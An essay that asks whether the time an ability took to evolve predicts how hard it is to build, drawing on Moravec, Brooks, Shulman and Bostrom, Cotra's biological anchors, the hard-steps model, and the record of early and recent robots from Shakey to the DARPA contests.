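When Moravec forecast human-level robots by about 2038, he assumed that the time an ability took to evolve is a rough guide to how hard it is to build. If so, an ability that took 300 million years to evolve should be about ten times as hard to build as one that took 30 million, and engineers can use the fossil record to predict when they will build each ability. Roboticists first defended the assumption by pointing to how badly early robots saw and moved. Later writers tried to estimate how much computation evolution had involved, and whether its success on Earth was typical or a fluke.

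### Brooks and the fossil record

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that sensing and moving are much harder than language, reasoning and expertise, since they took far longer to evolve. He dated single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to 550 million, mammals to 250 million and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and expert knowledge a few hundred. He concluded that the later abilities must be "rather simple" once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and breed.

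He therefore wanted researchers to build complete robots that sense and act, and to add abilities in layers, instead of writing programs that manipulate symbols. He pointed out that an elephant has intelligence worth studying even though it doesn't play chess. He made the same case in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991).

Brooks also considered another explanation for the dates, that change sped up because animals had acquired symbols. If so, AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He rejected this explanation because mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than robots whose actions depended closely on their sensors. That was fair evidence about 1980s robots, but it has little bearing on programs that have no body to control.

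His dates also include a lot of time unrelated to perception. Almost 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years passed before the first fish, and for most of that time all life was microscopic. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that much of natural selection may have gone into the molecules that supply cells with energy, whereas engineers can use mains electricity. Brooks's argument survives in a narrower form if the count starts with nervous systems, which makes more sense. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about 6 million years ago, so the distinctively human abilities evolved in only about 1% of the time since nervous systems appeared.

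### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers can more easily match adults at reasoning than small children at seeing and moving. In 1991 Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. As an example from arithmetic, he used the calculation of π. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong, whereas a computer produced more than a billion digits in 1989.

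His explanation was that survival had depended on seeing and moving well for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain evolved to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it, but they hadn't noticed because they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived.

On this account, reasoning is easy to match partly because people do it badly. Moravec illustrated this in 2003 by imagining the neurons used for sight and movement rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. Such a brain would calculate a million times as fast as a 1-MIPS computer. A machine can beat people with little computing power at a task they do badly, but that doesn't show how hard the ability was to produce. Matching human language might still require most of the machinery that evolved earlier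 for other purposes.

The paradox may also come partly from the choice of examples. People notice tasks that are easy for people but hard for computers, or the reverse, and overlook tasks that are easy for both, such as putting five numbers in order, or hard for both, such as forecasting the weather a year ahead. Establishing a general rule would require listing tasks before anyone knew how machines would do on them.

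The history of AI fits the evolutionary explanation fairly well, since theorem proving, chess and conversation all came before general household work. An important exception is that neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs about ten years before they could hold a fluent conversation, although vision is hundreds of millions of years older than language. The supply of examples may explain the order of these advances better than evolutionary age does. Researchers had more than a million labelled photographs in ImageNet, and the internet later gave them trillions of words, but they had no comparable record of the forces and movements involved in folding laundry.

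The assumption fails badly if it means that engineering time is proportional to evolutionary time. At a ratio of ten million to one, engineers should have needed about seven months to match everything that evolved in the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, probably including language. But ChatGPT appeared 68 years after IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated machine translation in 1954. Moravec could reply that language had to wait for sufficiently powerful computers, but then the date depended on computing power, and the time language took to evolve didn't help predict it.

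Brooks was right that engineers would find some late-evolving abilities easier to build than older ones. But he expected those abilities to be simple only for a machine that could already sense and act in the world, whereas language models learned to write essays and prove theorems without a body.

### Evolution as a search

One can also treat evolution as a search through possible designs, scored by the number of surviving offspring. Measuring that search by the computation it involved, instead of by years, avoids the problem that a year of evolution and a year of engineering contain very different amounts of trial and error.

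Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments for AI that start from evolution. The first is that blind selection found human intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard and engineers will probably solve it before long. They note that this argument needs some independent reason for confidence in engineers. The second is that people could run an artificial version of natural selection on fast computers. This argument depends on how much computing power that would take.

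One estimate of the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems starts with 10^19 insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10^24 neurons in total, and other animals might raise that to 10^25. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP a second. The most detailed simulations take around 10^10, while models that treat groups of neurons together might need only 1 to 10 per neuron. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the required computing power by 10^9.

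They concluded that the computer would have to sustain between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP a second for a year. The upper figure follows from their inputs (10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9), but the lower one looks a thousand times too low, since the lowest inputs they list give 10^34. Correcting it and multiplying by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total of between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 FLOP a second, and they calculated that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

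Artificial selection could be far more efficient than natural selection, which does not favour intelligence alone. A bigger brain uses more energy and delays maturity, lethal mutations keep recurring, and much selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites. An engineer could avoid all this, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the efficiency gain would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Their calculation is therefore too uncertain to predict a date. It also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could be small for an abstract test or enormous for a realistic world.

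### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of "transformative AI", meaning AI that could raise world economic growth roughly tenfold. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used several biological quantities as guides to the training compute such a system would need. She calculated the largest of them, the evolution anchor, as follows:

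- The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
- About 10^21 nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at any time, and she took this as the average population of human ancestors.
- Each nematode's nervous system does about 10,000 FLOP a second, which makes 10^25 a second for the whole population.
- Multiplying 10^25 by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

The arithmetic is correct. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts this anchor at 10^45, but Cotra's report has 10^41. The dispute over when nervous systems began hardly changes the result, because dates from 580 to 745 million years ago give 1.8 to 2.4 × 10^41. The number of worms matters more, since her estimate ranges from 10^20 to 10^22. Her result is also close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, because both rely on counting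 the world's small animals.

Her other anchors were much lower. For three of them, she assumed a neural network somewhat larger than a brain and varied how long the network had to act before its developers could tell whether a change had helped.

| Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient machines | 10^28 |
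| Large neural network, about 30 seconds per test | 10^31 |
| Search over as many numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Large neural network, about 9 hours per test | 3 × 10^34 |
| Large neural network, about a year per test | 10^38 |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |

Cotra treated the evolution anchor more as an upper bound than as a best guess. She gave it a weight of 10%, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. She also put the chance that even more computation would be needed at about 10%, and thought 25% defensible.

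Actual training runs use far less computation by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, among the largest published estimates for any run. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP a second, that equals about 50 seconds of evolution.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Equivalent time in evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.01 seconds |
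| PaLM, a Google language model | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.25 seconds |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 seconds |

Evolution therefore involved about 200 trillion times as much computation as Grok 4's training. Cotra's requirement applies to 2020, and developers' methods have improved since then. Astral Codex Ten reports that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra expected an improvement of about 30% a year. Five years at the faster pace would make each FLOP 243 times as useful, but evolution's total would still be almost a trillion times larger. Newer models have probably used more computation than Grok 4, but a run a hundred times as large would correspond to only about 83 minutes of evolution.

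Cotra observed that if capability depended on repeating evolution's computation, AlphaStar should have been only as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. Today's language models are far more capable than those animals, so conversation, programming and mathematics don't require as much computation as evolution used. One reason is that training gives much more detailed feedback than natural selection. The number of offspring an animal leaves gives little information about which of its genes helped, whereas a training step calculates how to adjust every number in the model. Abilities that models still lack could still require much more computation.

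The comparison also undercounts the machine side. Evolution's total includes every animal that died without descendants, but the figure for Grok 4 covers one training run and omits earlier failed experiments and the thinking of the people who designed the model.

### Hard steps and selection effects

These estimates assume that evolution on a planet like Earth would usually produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if it did so on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Every civilisation would still find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, because nobody evolves on the others to notice the failures. This bias is called an observation selection effect. If intelligence were that rare, repeating evolution reliably would require simulating a vast number of planets, and estimates based on one planet would be far too low.

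The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution suggests intelligence is rare. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total. Biologists know of no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, people would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably far longer and that intelligence evolved on Earth in time only by luck.

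His model involves hard steps, evolutionary transitions with an expected waiting time longer than the time available. A simple example shows why the fossil record reveals so little about them. Suppose that a step has the same chance of happening in every year, that it takes τ years on average, and that a planet has a window of W years. On the planets where it happens in time, the average wait is

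τ − W / (e^(W/τ) − 1)

With a window of 5 billion years, this gives:

| True average wait (billion years) | Planets that succeed | Average wait on those planets (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 63% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 9.5% | 2.46 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 2.50 |

The last step is a hundred times as difficult as the one before it, yet observers on successful planets would see nearly the same wait for both. Observed time is a good guide to difficulty only for the easy step in the first row. This is a serious problem for Brooks and Moravec, because we can't tell from the fossil record which steps were easy.

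The model does limit how many hard steps there can have been. If several must happen in order, the gaps between them tend to be similar on successful planets, and the gap between the last step and the end of the window tends to be about as long. If n hard steps all finish within the window, the chance that they finish within the first fraction f of it is f^n. Earth's window is about 5.5 billion years, with 1.1 billion left, so f is 0.8. Seven steps would finish this early on 21% of successful planets, and 20 steps on about 1%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were few hard steps, with at most one since the split from chimpanzees. This counts against any explanation of human intelligence that needs a long run of lucky accidents in the past 6 million years.

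Animals outside the human line provide further evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, but octopuses still evolved memory and tool use, as crows and elephants did separately. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that octopuses will be intelligent, so getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal was probably not very hard. These animals might still have brains that couldn't evolve further towards human abilities. They also share with humans an ancestor that already had neurons, and the evolution of neurons could have been a lucky accident. If comb jellies evolved neurons independently, as some biologists suspect, neurons are less likely to have been an accident.

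The strength of the selection effect depends on an unsettled question in probability. On one view, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers. Human existence is then no evidence of whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, and the evidence has to come from timing and other animals. On another view, the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories under which more observers exist. It is then almost impossible to believe that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, regardless of the fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. They judge that the evolutionary case for AI holds up on either view, but with only moderate support under the self-sampling assumption.

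Daniel Mills and three co-authors challenged the hard-steps model itself in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Science Advances, 2025). They propose that there may have been no hard steps. A transition may look unique because other lineages that made it died out, or because the first to succeed left no room for competitors. They attribute the late arrival of humans to changes in Earth's environment, such as the slow rise of oxygen, which made complex life possible in stages. If so, much of the wait before animals was due to the chemistry of the oceans and atmosphere, and its length is almost no evidence of how hard brains are to design.

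Carter's supporters can reply that this only replaces one coincidence with another, since it doesn't explain why oxygen took billions of years to build up, a time similar to the life of the Sun, rather than a million years or a trillion. Delays and hard steps can also coexist, and Shulman and Bostrom note that built-in delays reduce the number of hard steps that fit into Earth's history. We know of only one planet with life, so neither side can settle the matter. But both explanations undermine the use of evolutionary time as a measure of engineering difficulty.

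### What machines inherit

Machines had a head start that nervous systems lacked, because evolved human brains designed them and language models learn from text that people wrote. On this view, machines went from calculators to theorem provers in 80 years because they inherited much of what evolution had produced. Moravec would have accepted part of this. He described two forms of human heredity, one carried by DNA and the other by language, books and machines, and he saw intelligent machines as continuing the second.

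A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the inheritance. Cotra estimates that a human brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. Around 100 billion people have ever lived, so their brains did up to 10^35 FLOP, about 200 million times Grok 4's training compute. The inheritance is smaller than this because many people died young and only a small part of their thinking was written down. But a comparison that counts only the training run still leaves out a very large contribution from people.

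The objection applies less to systems such as DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and beat the strongest programs of the time. People still supplied the learning method and the rules, and the rules let the computer simulate millions of games perfectly. No such simulator exists for most of what people do, which is one reason developers have relied heavily on human examples.

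AI researchers disagree about how far learning from text can substitute for evolution. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already built in most of what it needs to run, and Karpathy sees pretraining as the practical way to give a model a comparable starting point. He added that pretraining also gives the model knowledge, which evolution mostly doesn't give animals.

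Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Patel a month later that the analogy holds only in part. He accepted that evolution may have given people a large head start in seeing and moving. But he said mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have done the same, and people still learn them from far less data than models need. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, beyond any knowledge they are born with. Cotra estimates that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

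If Sutskever is right, models have acquired much of what people have learned, but not people's ability to learn it so quickly. That ability is central to Cotra's evolution anchor, which assumes that a transformative model would need some skill favoured by natural selection, such as learning from few examples. The success of language models shows that engineers can reproduce many human abilities without as much computation as evolution used, but it doesn't show how much computation it would take to build a machine that learns as efficiently as a child.

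## Robots of the 1960s and 1970s: what they did

Brooks and Moravec drew their conclusions about evolution partly from experience with early robots. Factory arms in the 1960s and 1970s replayed movements that a person had recorded, while a few laboratory machines used cameras to find objects and ran programs that chose their actions. The factory arms did far more useful work, but the laboratory machines are a better guide to machine intelligence at the time.

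### Machines that repeated fixed movements

General Motors put the first Unimate, a hydraulic arm, to work in a New Jersey factory in 1961. George Devol had invented it, and Joseph Engelberger's company Unimation sold it. The arm lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine. To set it up, an operator moved it through the job and recorded each position on a magnetic drum, and the arm then repeated those positions for every casting. It had no camera, so it would have reached for the usual spot even if a casting had landed in the wrong place.

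Driverless vehicles had similar limits. Moravec traces the vehicles to 1954, when an electric cart made by Barrett Electronics began pulling loads around a grocery warehouse in South Carolina. Such vehicles commonly followed signal-emitting wires buried in the floor. In *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, Raphael (1972) wrote that industrial machines by the early 1970s had considerable strength and dexterity but almost no ability to perceive or solve problems.

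### Cameras, arms and blocks

In about 1961, Henry Ernst at MIT built what Raphael considered probably the first modern robot. He connected a remote-controlled arm to a small computer and put touch sensors and crude light sensors in its fingertips. At best, the robot could grope around a tabletop and pick up whatever it bumped into.

Vision took longer. In the early 1960s, Lawrence Roberts wrote a program that turned a photograph of a simple solid into an outline drawing and then identified the shape. By 1970, researchers at MIT had connected programs like this to a robot arm. Their "copy demo" system looked at a small structure of blocks and built a copy from spare ones. A year later, a Stanford group used a camera and an arm to solve Instant Insanity, a puzzle made of four cubes with coloured faces.

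In Moravec's account, the best camera-and-arm programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely, even though white blocks on a black tabletop made the task easier. He thought a six-month-old child did much better. He was writing up to 30 years later and gave no counts of successes and failures, so his account is a general impression.

Ambler and colleagues described the later version of Freddy, a robot at the University of Edinburgh, in *A Versatile System for Computer-Controlled Assembly* (1975). The robot could assemble a toy car, or a peg with rings, from a heap of parts. It separated the parts, recognised them with an overhead camera and put them together by feel. To set it up for a new product, people spent an hour or two showing it the parts and a day or two programming the assembly movements. Freddy sensed far more than a Unimate did, but people still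 decided the order of assembly.

### Shakey

From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed Shakey, a mobile robot that made its own plans. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey* that the project's founders wanted to combine the separate branches of AI in one machine. *Life* magazine called Shakey the "first electronic person" in 1970, according to SRI's *Shakey the Robot*.

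Shakey was a rack of electronics on a wheeled platform about 90 centimetres long and 60 wide. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the team's detailed technical reports on the machine. A movable head carried a television camera and an optical range-finder, and seven "cat-whisker" touch sensors detected collisions. Shakey had no arm, so it pushed things with a bar at the front. Its first rubber wheels made it rock, and the camera couldn't take a picture until the rocking stopped, so the engineers stiffened the wheels.

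Shakey's computer was too large to fit on the vehicle, so it controlled the robot by radio. The first computer was an SDS 940, with memory equivalent to about 190 kilobytes. The team later replaced it with a PDP-10 that had nearly 900 kilobytes. The camera's pictures measured either 120 by 120 or 240 by 240 points, in 32 shades of grey.

The researchers also simplified the surroundings. Shakey operated in a set of seven rooms and connecting spaces, about 11 by 14 metres in all, that held large boxes and wedges. The team first painted these objects black for contrast, but changed to plain red, grey or white because the range-finder needed more reflected light. They avoided shadows with overhead lighting and pale walls, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and used dark baseboards to show where the walls began.

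#### Why the first version failed at long tasks

SRI finished a first version of its robot in 1969. It could go to a stated position or push three objects together, but Raphael reported that any long, complicated plan had "virtually no chance" of success. The program worked out a list of actions and carried them out without checking whether each had worked, so small errors ruined the rest of the plan.

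Any machine that can't detect its own mistakes is less likely to complete a plan the more actions the plan has. If, for illustration, each action works 90% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a plan of 5 actions succeeds 59% of the time and a plan of 20 succeeds 12% of the time.

The first version also kept several descriptions of the world, including a grid map for finding routes and a set of logical statements for planning. The computer had too little memory to update them all together, so they became inconsistent. Raphael recalled that fitting the programs into the machine was becoming more work than the research.

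#### One task, step by step

The second version of Shakey, finished around the end of 1971, used one set of logical statements and checked its progress. Its planning program, STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), described each action by the conditions it needed, the facts it made untrue and the facts it made true. To go through a door, for example, Shakey had to be next to it, and the door had to be unblocked on both sides. The action then removed the statement that Shakey was in the first room and added one that it was in the second. STRIPS searched for a chain of such actions that would make the goal true.

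Nilsson's collection follows one task from start to finish:

1. Shakey starts in the "Unimate room". A researcher types an English sentence asking it to use a certain box to block one of the doors of another room, which has a clock on the wall.
2. A program translates the sentence into a logical statement, and STRIPS finds five actions that would make it true. Shakey must go to the first door, pass through it, cross the next room to a second door, pass through that and push the box into place.
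3. A supervising program called PLANEX starts the plan. Shakey's model lists the contents of the next room as unknown, so the camera takes a picture through the doorway. The way is clear, and Shakey goes in.
4. The researchers put an extra box in front of the second door. Another picture shows the obstruction. A vision program measures the box, names it and adds it to the model.
5. PLANEX keeps the same general plan but substitutes different doors, and Shakey takes a longer route through the computer room.
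6. Shakey reaches the clock room, pushes the chosen box around another one and leaves it against the door.

PLANEX could change the route because STRIPS had stored the plan with blanks in place of particular rooms and doors. The system also kept the plan, and when the researchers later asked Shakey to move the extra box away, it reused the plan's first four actions to get there. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) saw this as a form of learning that could shorten planning for similar tasks.

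Shakey also needed the camera to keep track of its position. The system estimated position from how far the wheels had turned, and the error grew with every move. When the error became too large, the camera photographed a known corner or doorjamb, and a program calculated where the robot was from the image.

The team wrote this account as a plan for an experiment, then carried out the experiment and filmed it. A film can show that the task was possible, but not how long it usually took or how often it failed. The SRI reports describe the robot in general as very slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, estimates in Kuipers and colleagues' retrospective that it probably travelled less than a kilometre in total. Over six years, that averages under half a metre a day.

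#### What its vision could not do

SRI had hoped to use existing vision programs but found very few. Its own general method divided a picture into patches of similar brightness, then tried to name each one. A technical note by Richard Duda, which Nilsson includes, lists 14 possible names, such as floor, wall, door and thermostat. A picture with 10 patches can therefore be named in 14^10, or about 290 billion, ways.

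The program reduced this number with rules about which things can be next to each other. For example, a patch with wall directly above it can't be the baseboard's reflection in the floor. The program then searched for the permitted set of names that best fitted how the patches looked. The team completed such a program for boxes and wedges in a simple room but not for ordinary corridors. The second Shakey mostly used small, specialised vision routines instead, such as the one for checking its position.

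Shakey's planning method also limited what it could do. Its plans were fixed sequences without loops, so it was difficult even to state a goal like Raphael's example of going down a hall and taking a picture through every open doorway. The planner also assumed that nothing moved except the robot.

### The Stanford Cart

The Stanford Cart could operate in a less carefully prepared room. Stanford built it in the early 1960s to study how people on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon. Moravec later wrote a program that let a computer drive it around obstacles using only television pictures, and described the results in *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (1983).

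At each stop, the camera slid along a rail about half a metre long and took nine pictures. The program picked out distinctive spots in one picture and looked for the same spots in the others. A nearby object shifts more between two viewpoints than a distant one, so the program could estimate each spot's distance from the size of its shift. It combined the estimates from all 36 pairs of pictures, which reduced the effect of mistaken matches.

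The program then marked the spots as obstacles on a floor plan, calculated a path around them and moved the Cart about a metre. After the next set of pictures, it compared the spots' old and new positions to work out how far the Cart had actually moved. Shakey needed a map of known landmarks for this, but the Cart built its own map as it travelled.

In 1979 the Cart crossed a room full of chairs without human help in about five hours. Moravec's paper reports several successful courses of about 20 metres, each taking about that long. The average speed was therefore

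20 metres ÷ 5 hours = 4 metres an hour, or about 1.1 millimetres a second.

Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover the same distance in about 14 seconds. The Cart spent nearly all of its time computing, at 10 to 15 minutes per metre.

Other runs failed. The program needed distinctive spots to track, so it could miss an object with large, plain surfaces. Outdoors, shadows moved while the computer was working, which interfered with the program's attempts to match one set of pictures to the next.

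The Cart saw its surroundings better than Shakey did, but it had a much simpler job. It could reach a given position without hitting anything, whereas Shakey could work out that it had to enter another room and move a box. We can't calculate a rate of progress from 1972 to 1979 by comparing the two, because no one gave them the same test.

### Why progress seemed to stall

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec argues that a lack of computing power held robots back. Between the 1970s and 1990, the cost of a robot's computer fell from many millions of dollars to a few thousand, and the computer shrank from the size of a room to something a person could hold. But its speed stayed at about 1 MIPS, so robots had no more computing power for vision than before.

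In the early 1960s, AI programs ran on the most powerful computers available. When enthusiasm for the field faded, AI laboratories kept their old hardware, while weapons laboratories continued to upgrade to faster machines. Moravec adds that supercomputers made no economic sense for robots, because an hour on one cost at least $500 and a mobile robot could at best replace a driver who earned perhaps $10 an hour. Many AI researchers also shared McCarthy's view that existing computers were fast enough.

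His later work gives some support to the hardware explanation. By 2003 his mapping program, running at 1,000 MIPS, was fast enough for a robot to travel indoors at up to 60 centimetres a second. That is about 550 times the Cart's average speed, on roughly a thousand times the computing power. But he had also found ways to make such three-dimensional maps with a hundredth of the computation, so faster hardware alone doesn't account for the gain.

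In 1995, a vehicle using a 25-MIPS laptop drove itself across most of the United States, which is harder to explain by hardware alone. Even running 25 times as fast, the Cart's program would have needed about half a minute for each metre. The example shows that a method suited to the task could save an enormous amount of computation, but it doesn't refute Moravec, because following a road is easier than crossing a room of scattered chairs.

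Brooks blamed the method that Shakey and the Cart shared, which was to build a model of the world, plan with it and only then move. He wanted sensors to control a robot's actions more closely. This would have helped the Cart, because its model could be out of date before it moved. It is less clear how it would have helped Shakey choose which box to move and where to put it. The SRI team had already introduced some of this closer control in Shakey's second version by adding frequent checks and local corrections to the plan.

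Some projects lost their funding before anyone could test the limits of their methods. The US Defense Department's research agency had paid for much of the work on Shakey, but Kuipers and colleagues recall that it shifted its funding to speech recognition and programs that encoded expert knowledge. SRI stopped work on Shakey in 1972, while the team still had ideas to pursue.

In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the government's Science Research Council. *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), usually known as the Lighthill report, concluded that discoveries in AI had not had the major impact researchers had promised. He was particularly critical of research on general-purpose robots. One of his main objections was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger. Shakey's 290 billion sets of names for 10 patches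 are an example. McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised this problem from the beginning.

British support for AI fell sharply after the Lighthill report. This hurt the Edinburgh group, even though it had just shown that Freddy could assemble objects from a heap of parts. The report didn't end Shakey, which SRI had stopped the year before. Lighthill may also have identified a real difficulty, in which case the cuts were partly a result of slow progress as well as a cause of it.

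Feigenbaum offers another explanation, that robot builders and AI researchers had drifted apart. In 1993 he inspected a large humanoid robot at a Japanese company. It walked reliably and climbed stairs, but it had no program for solving problems or pursuing goals. The robot had enough space and power for a personal computer, but the project had no staff trained in AI. This is an account of one visit, told at a celebration of Shakey, but it describes a case where a shortage of computing power wasn't the immediate obstacle.

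Robots that left the laboratory also had to work for much longer than any demonstration. Moravec found that customers expected at least six months without trouble and rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, got lost or fell down stairs. Engineers could meet that expectation on fixed routes by correcting one failure after another, which helped keep wire-following vehicles in use for decades.

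Limited computing power most convincingly explains the slowness of the Cart, which spent hours calculating and only minutes moving, but it explains the period as a whole less well. Funding better explains when particular projects ended, and neither faster computers nor more money alone would have removed Shakey's need for painted boxes.

### What lasted

Shakey's software has remained in use longer than the robot. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) acknowledged that the robot and its tasks were simple by later standards, but said the project gave researchers a reason to develop methods that others could use.

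The best known is A* (pronounced "A star"), which finds routes. For each place it might explore next, it calculates

f = g + h

where g is the distance already travelled to that place and h is an estimate of the distance left. It always explores the place with the lowest total. Suppose one doorway is 3 metres along a route and an estimated 6 metres from the goal, while another is 5 metres along and an estimated 2 metres away. The totals are 9 and 7, so A* tries the second doorway first. If the estimates are never too high, as with straight-line distances, A* is certain to find a shortest route when one exists.

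A* also partly solves the combinatorial explosion, because a good estimate lets the program ignore most possible routes. Several leading journals rejected the paper before an engineering journal published it in 1968. Programs now use A* for driving directions, computer games and understanding written text, according to the Computer History Museum. The Mars rover Curiosity uses a descendant of it.

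Many later planning programs adopted the way STRIPS described actions, though not STRIPS itself. Duda and Peter Hart also improved the Hough transform, a method for finding lines in pictures. Kuipers and colleagues report that cars use the improved version to detect lane markings and warn drivers who drift out of their lane.

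## Later robot demonstrations and contests

Repeated contests are better evidence of progress than separate projects such as Shakey and the Stanford Cart, because many machines attempt the same task and outsiders record the failures as well as the successes.

### Driverless cars in the desert

In 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency that had funded much of the work on Shakey, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, in under ten hours. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what happened to each vehicle. The best one left the road after 7.4 miles and got stuck on a bank of earth. Another flipped over at its first sharp turn, and four failed at or near the start, including one that drove in a circle the wrong way.

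Nineteen months later, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile course. DARPA (2006) reports that five completed it, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's Stanley won with an average speed of 19.1 miles (31 kilometres) an hour.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that started | 13 | 23 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 |
| Longest distance | 7.4 miles | 132 miles (the whole course) |
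| Median distance | 0.75 miles | 26 miles |

The longest distance a vehicle covered rose at least 18-fold, and the median rose about 35-fold. The second course was not obviously easier, since it had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees and ended on a steep, narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side. But in both years the organisers supplied a dense list of points along the route, so the vehicles had to avoid obstacles between those points but did not have to find their own way across the desert.

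Selection explains some of the gain. DARPA had 195 applicants for the second contest, up from 106, and inspected 118 vehicles before choosing which to invite to the qualifying event. There, 23 of 43 teams finished a 2.5-mile test course at least once, but only five did so on all three runs.

Some of the failures in 2004, such as locked brakes, were also fairly easy to correct, so the first year of a new contest may be a poor guide to later years. Two contests give only one rate of improvement, so showing acceleration would take at least three.

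### Robots in a mock disaster

The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, held in California in June 2015, required robots to work in places built for people. According to WGBH (2015), 23 robots competed for a $2 million prize, and each had one hour to complete eight tasks, such as driving a car, opening a door and climbing stairs. The South Korean team KAIST won by completing all eight in 44 minutes 28 seconds. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a German robot with wheels on its legs that completed seven in 34 minutes but did not attempt the stairs.

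Videos of the falls became better known than the results. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that few robots fell in the rehearsal, so spectators were surprised when many fell on the first day. Few fell in the rehearsal partly because the organisers did not allow safety ropes, and two teams skipped most of the tasks because a fall might have wrecked the robot, according to Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, whose own team was one of the two, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* Robots at the 2013 trials had worn tethers that caught them, as Robohub points out, so the falls in 2015 don't show that robots had become less stable.

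Atkeson and colleagues also asked the teams how much their robots did on their own. Typically, a remote operator marked an object in the camera image, and the robot then measured it, planned its movements and kept its balance. No robot was fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that caused a fall, a long delay or a failed task.

Small changes also caused trouble. KAIST had difficulty with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and several robots failed on equipment that was meant to match what their teams had in the laboratory. None of the two-legged robots that fell got up again. Only two of the teams that attempted every task got through both days without people physically rescuing the robot.

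NASA's Valkyrie, another humanoid, did not do much better in a later study of bomb disposal. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports that 19 of 33 timed runs succeeded. Ten ended in falls, and four ended with the robot's legs in a position from which it could not continue walking. Even in the best case, the robot spent about half its time waiting for an operator.

### Running races in Beijing

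Beijing held the first half marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. Six of 21 robots finished, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) counted four, perhaps because it was published on race day, before the slowest robots had finished. TechNode (2025) reported that Tiangong Ultra won in 2 hours 40 minutes with three battery changes. Operators guided the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

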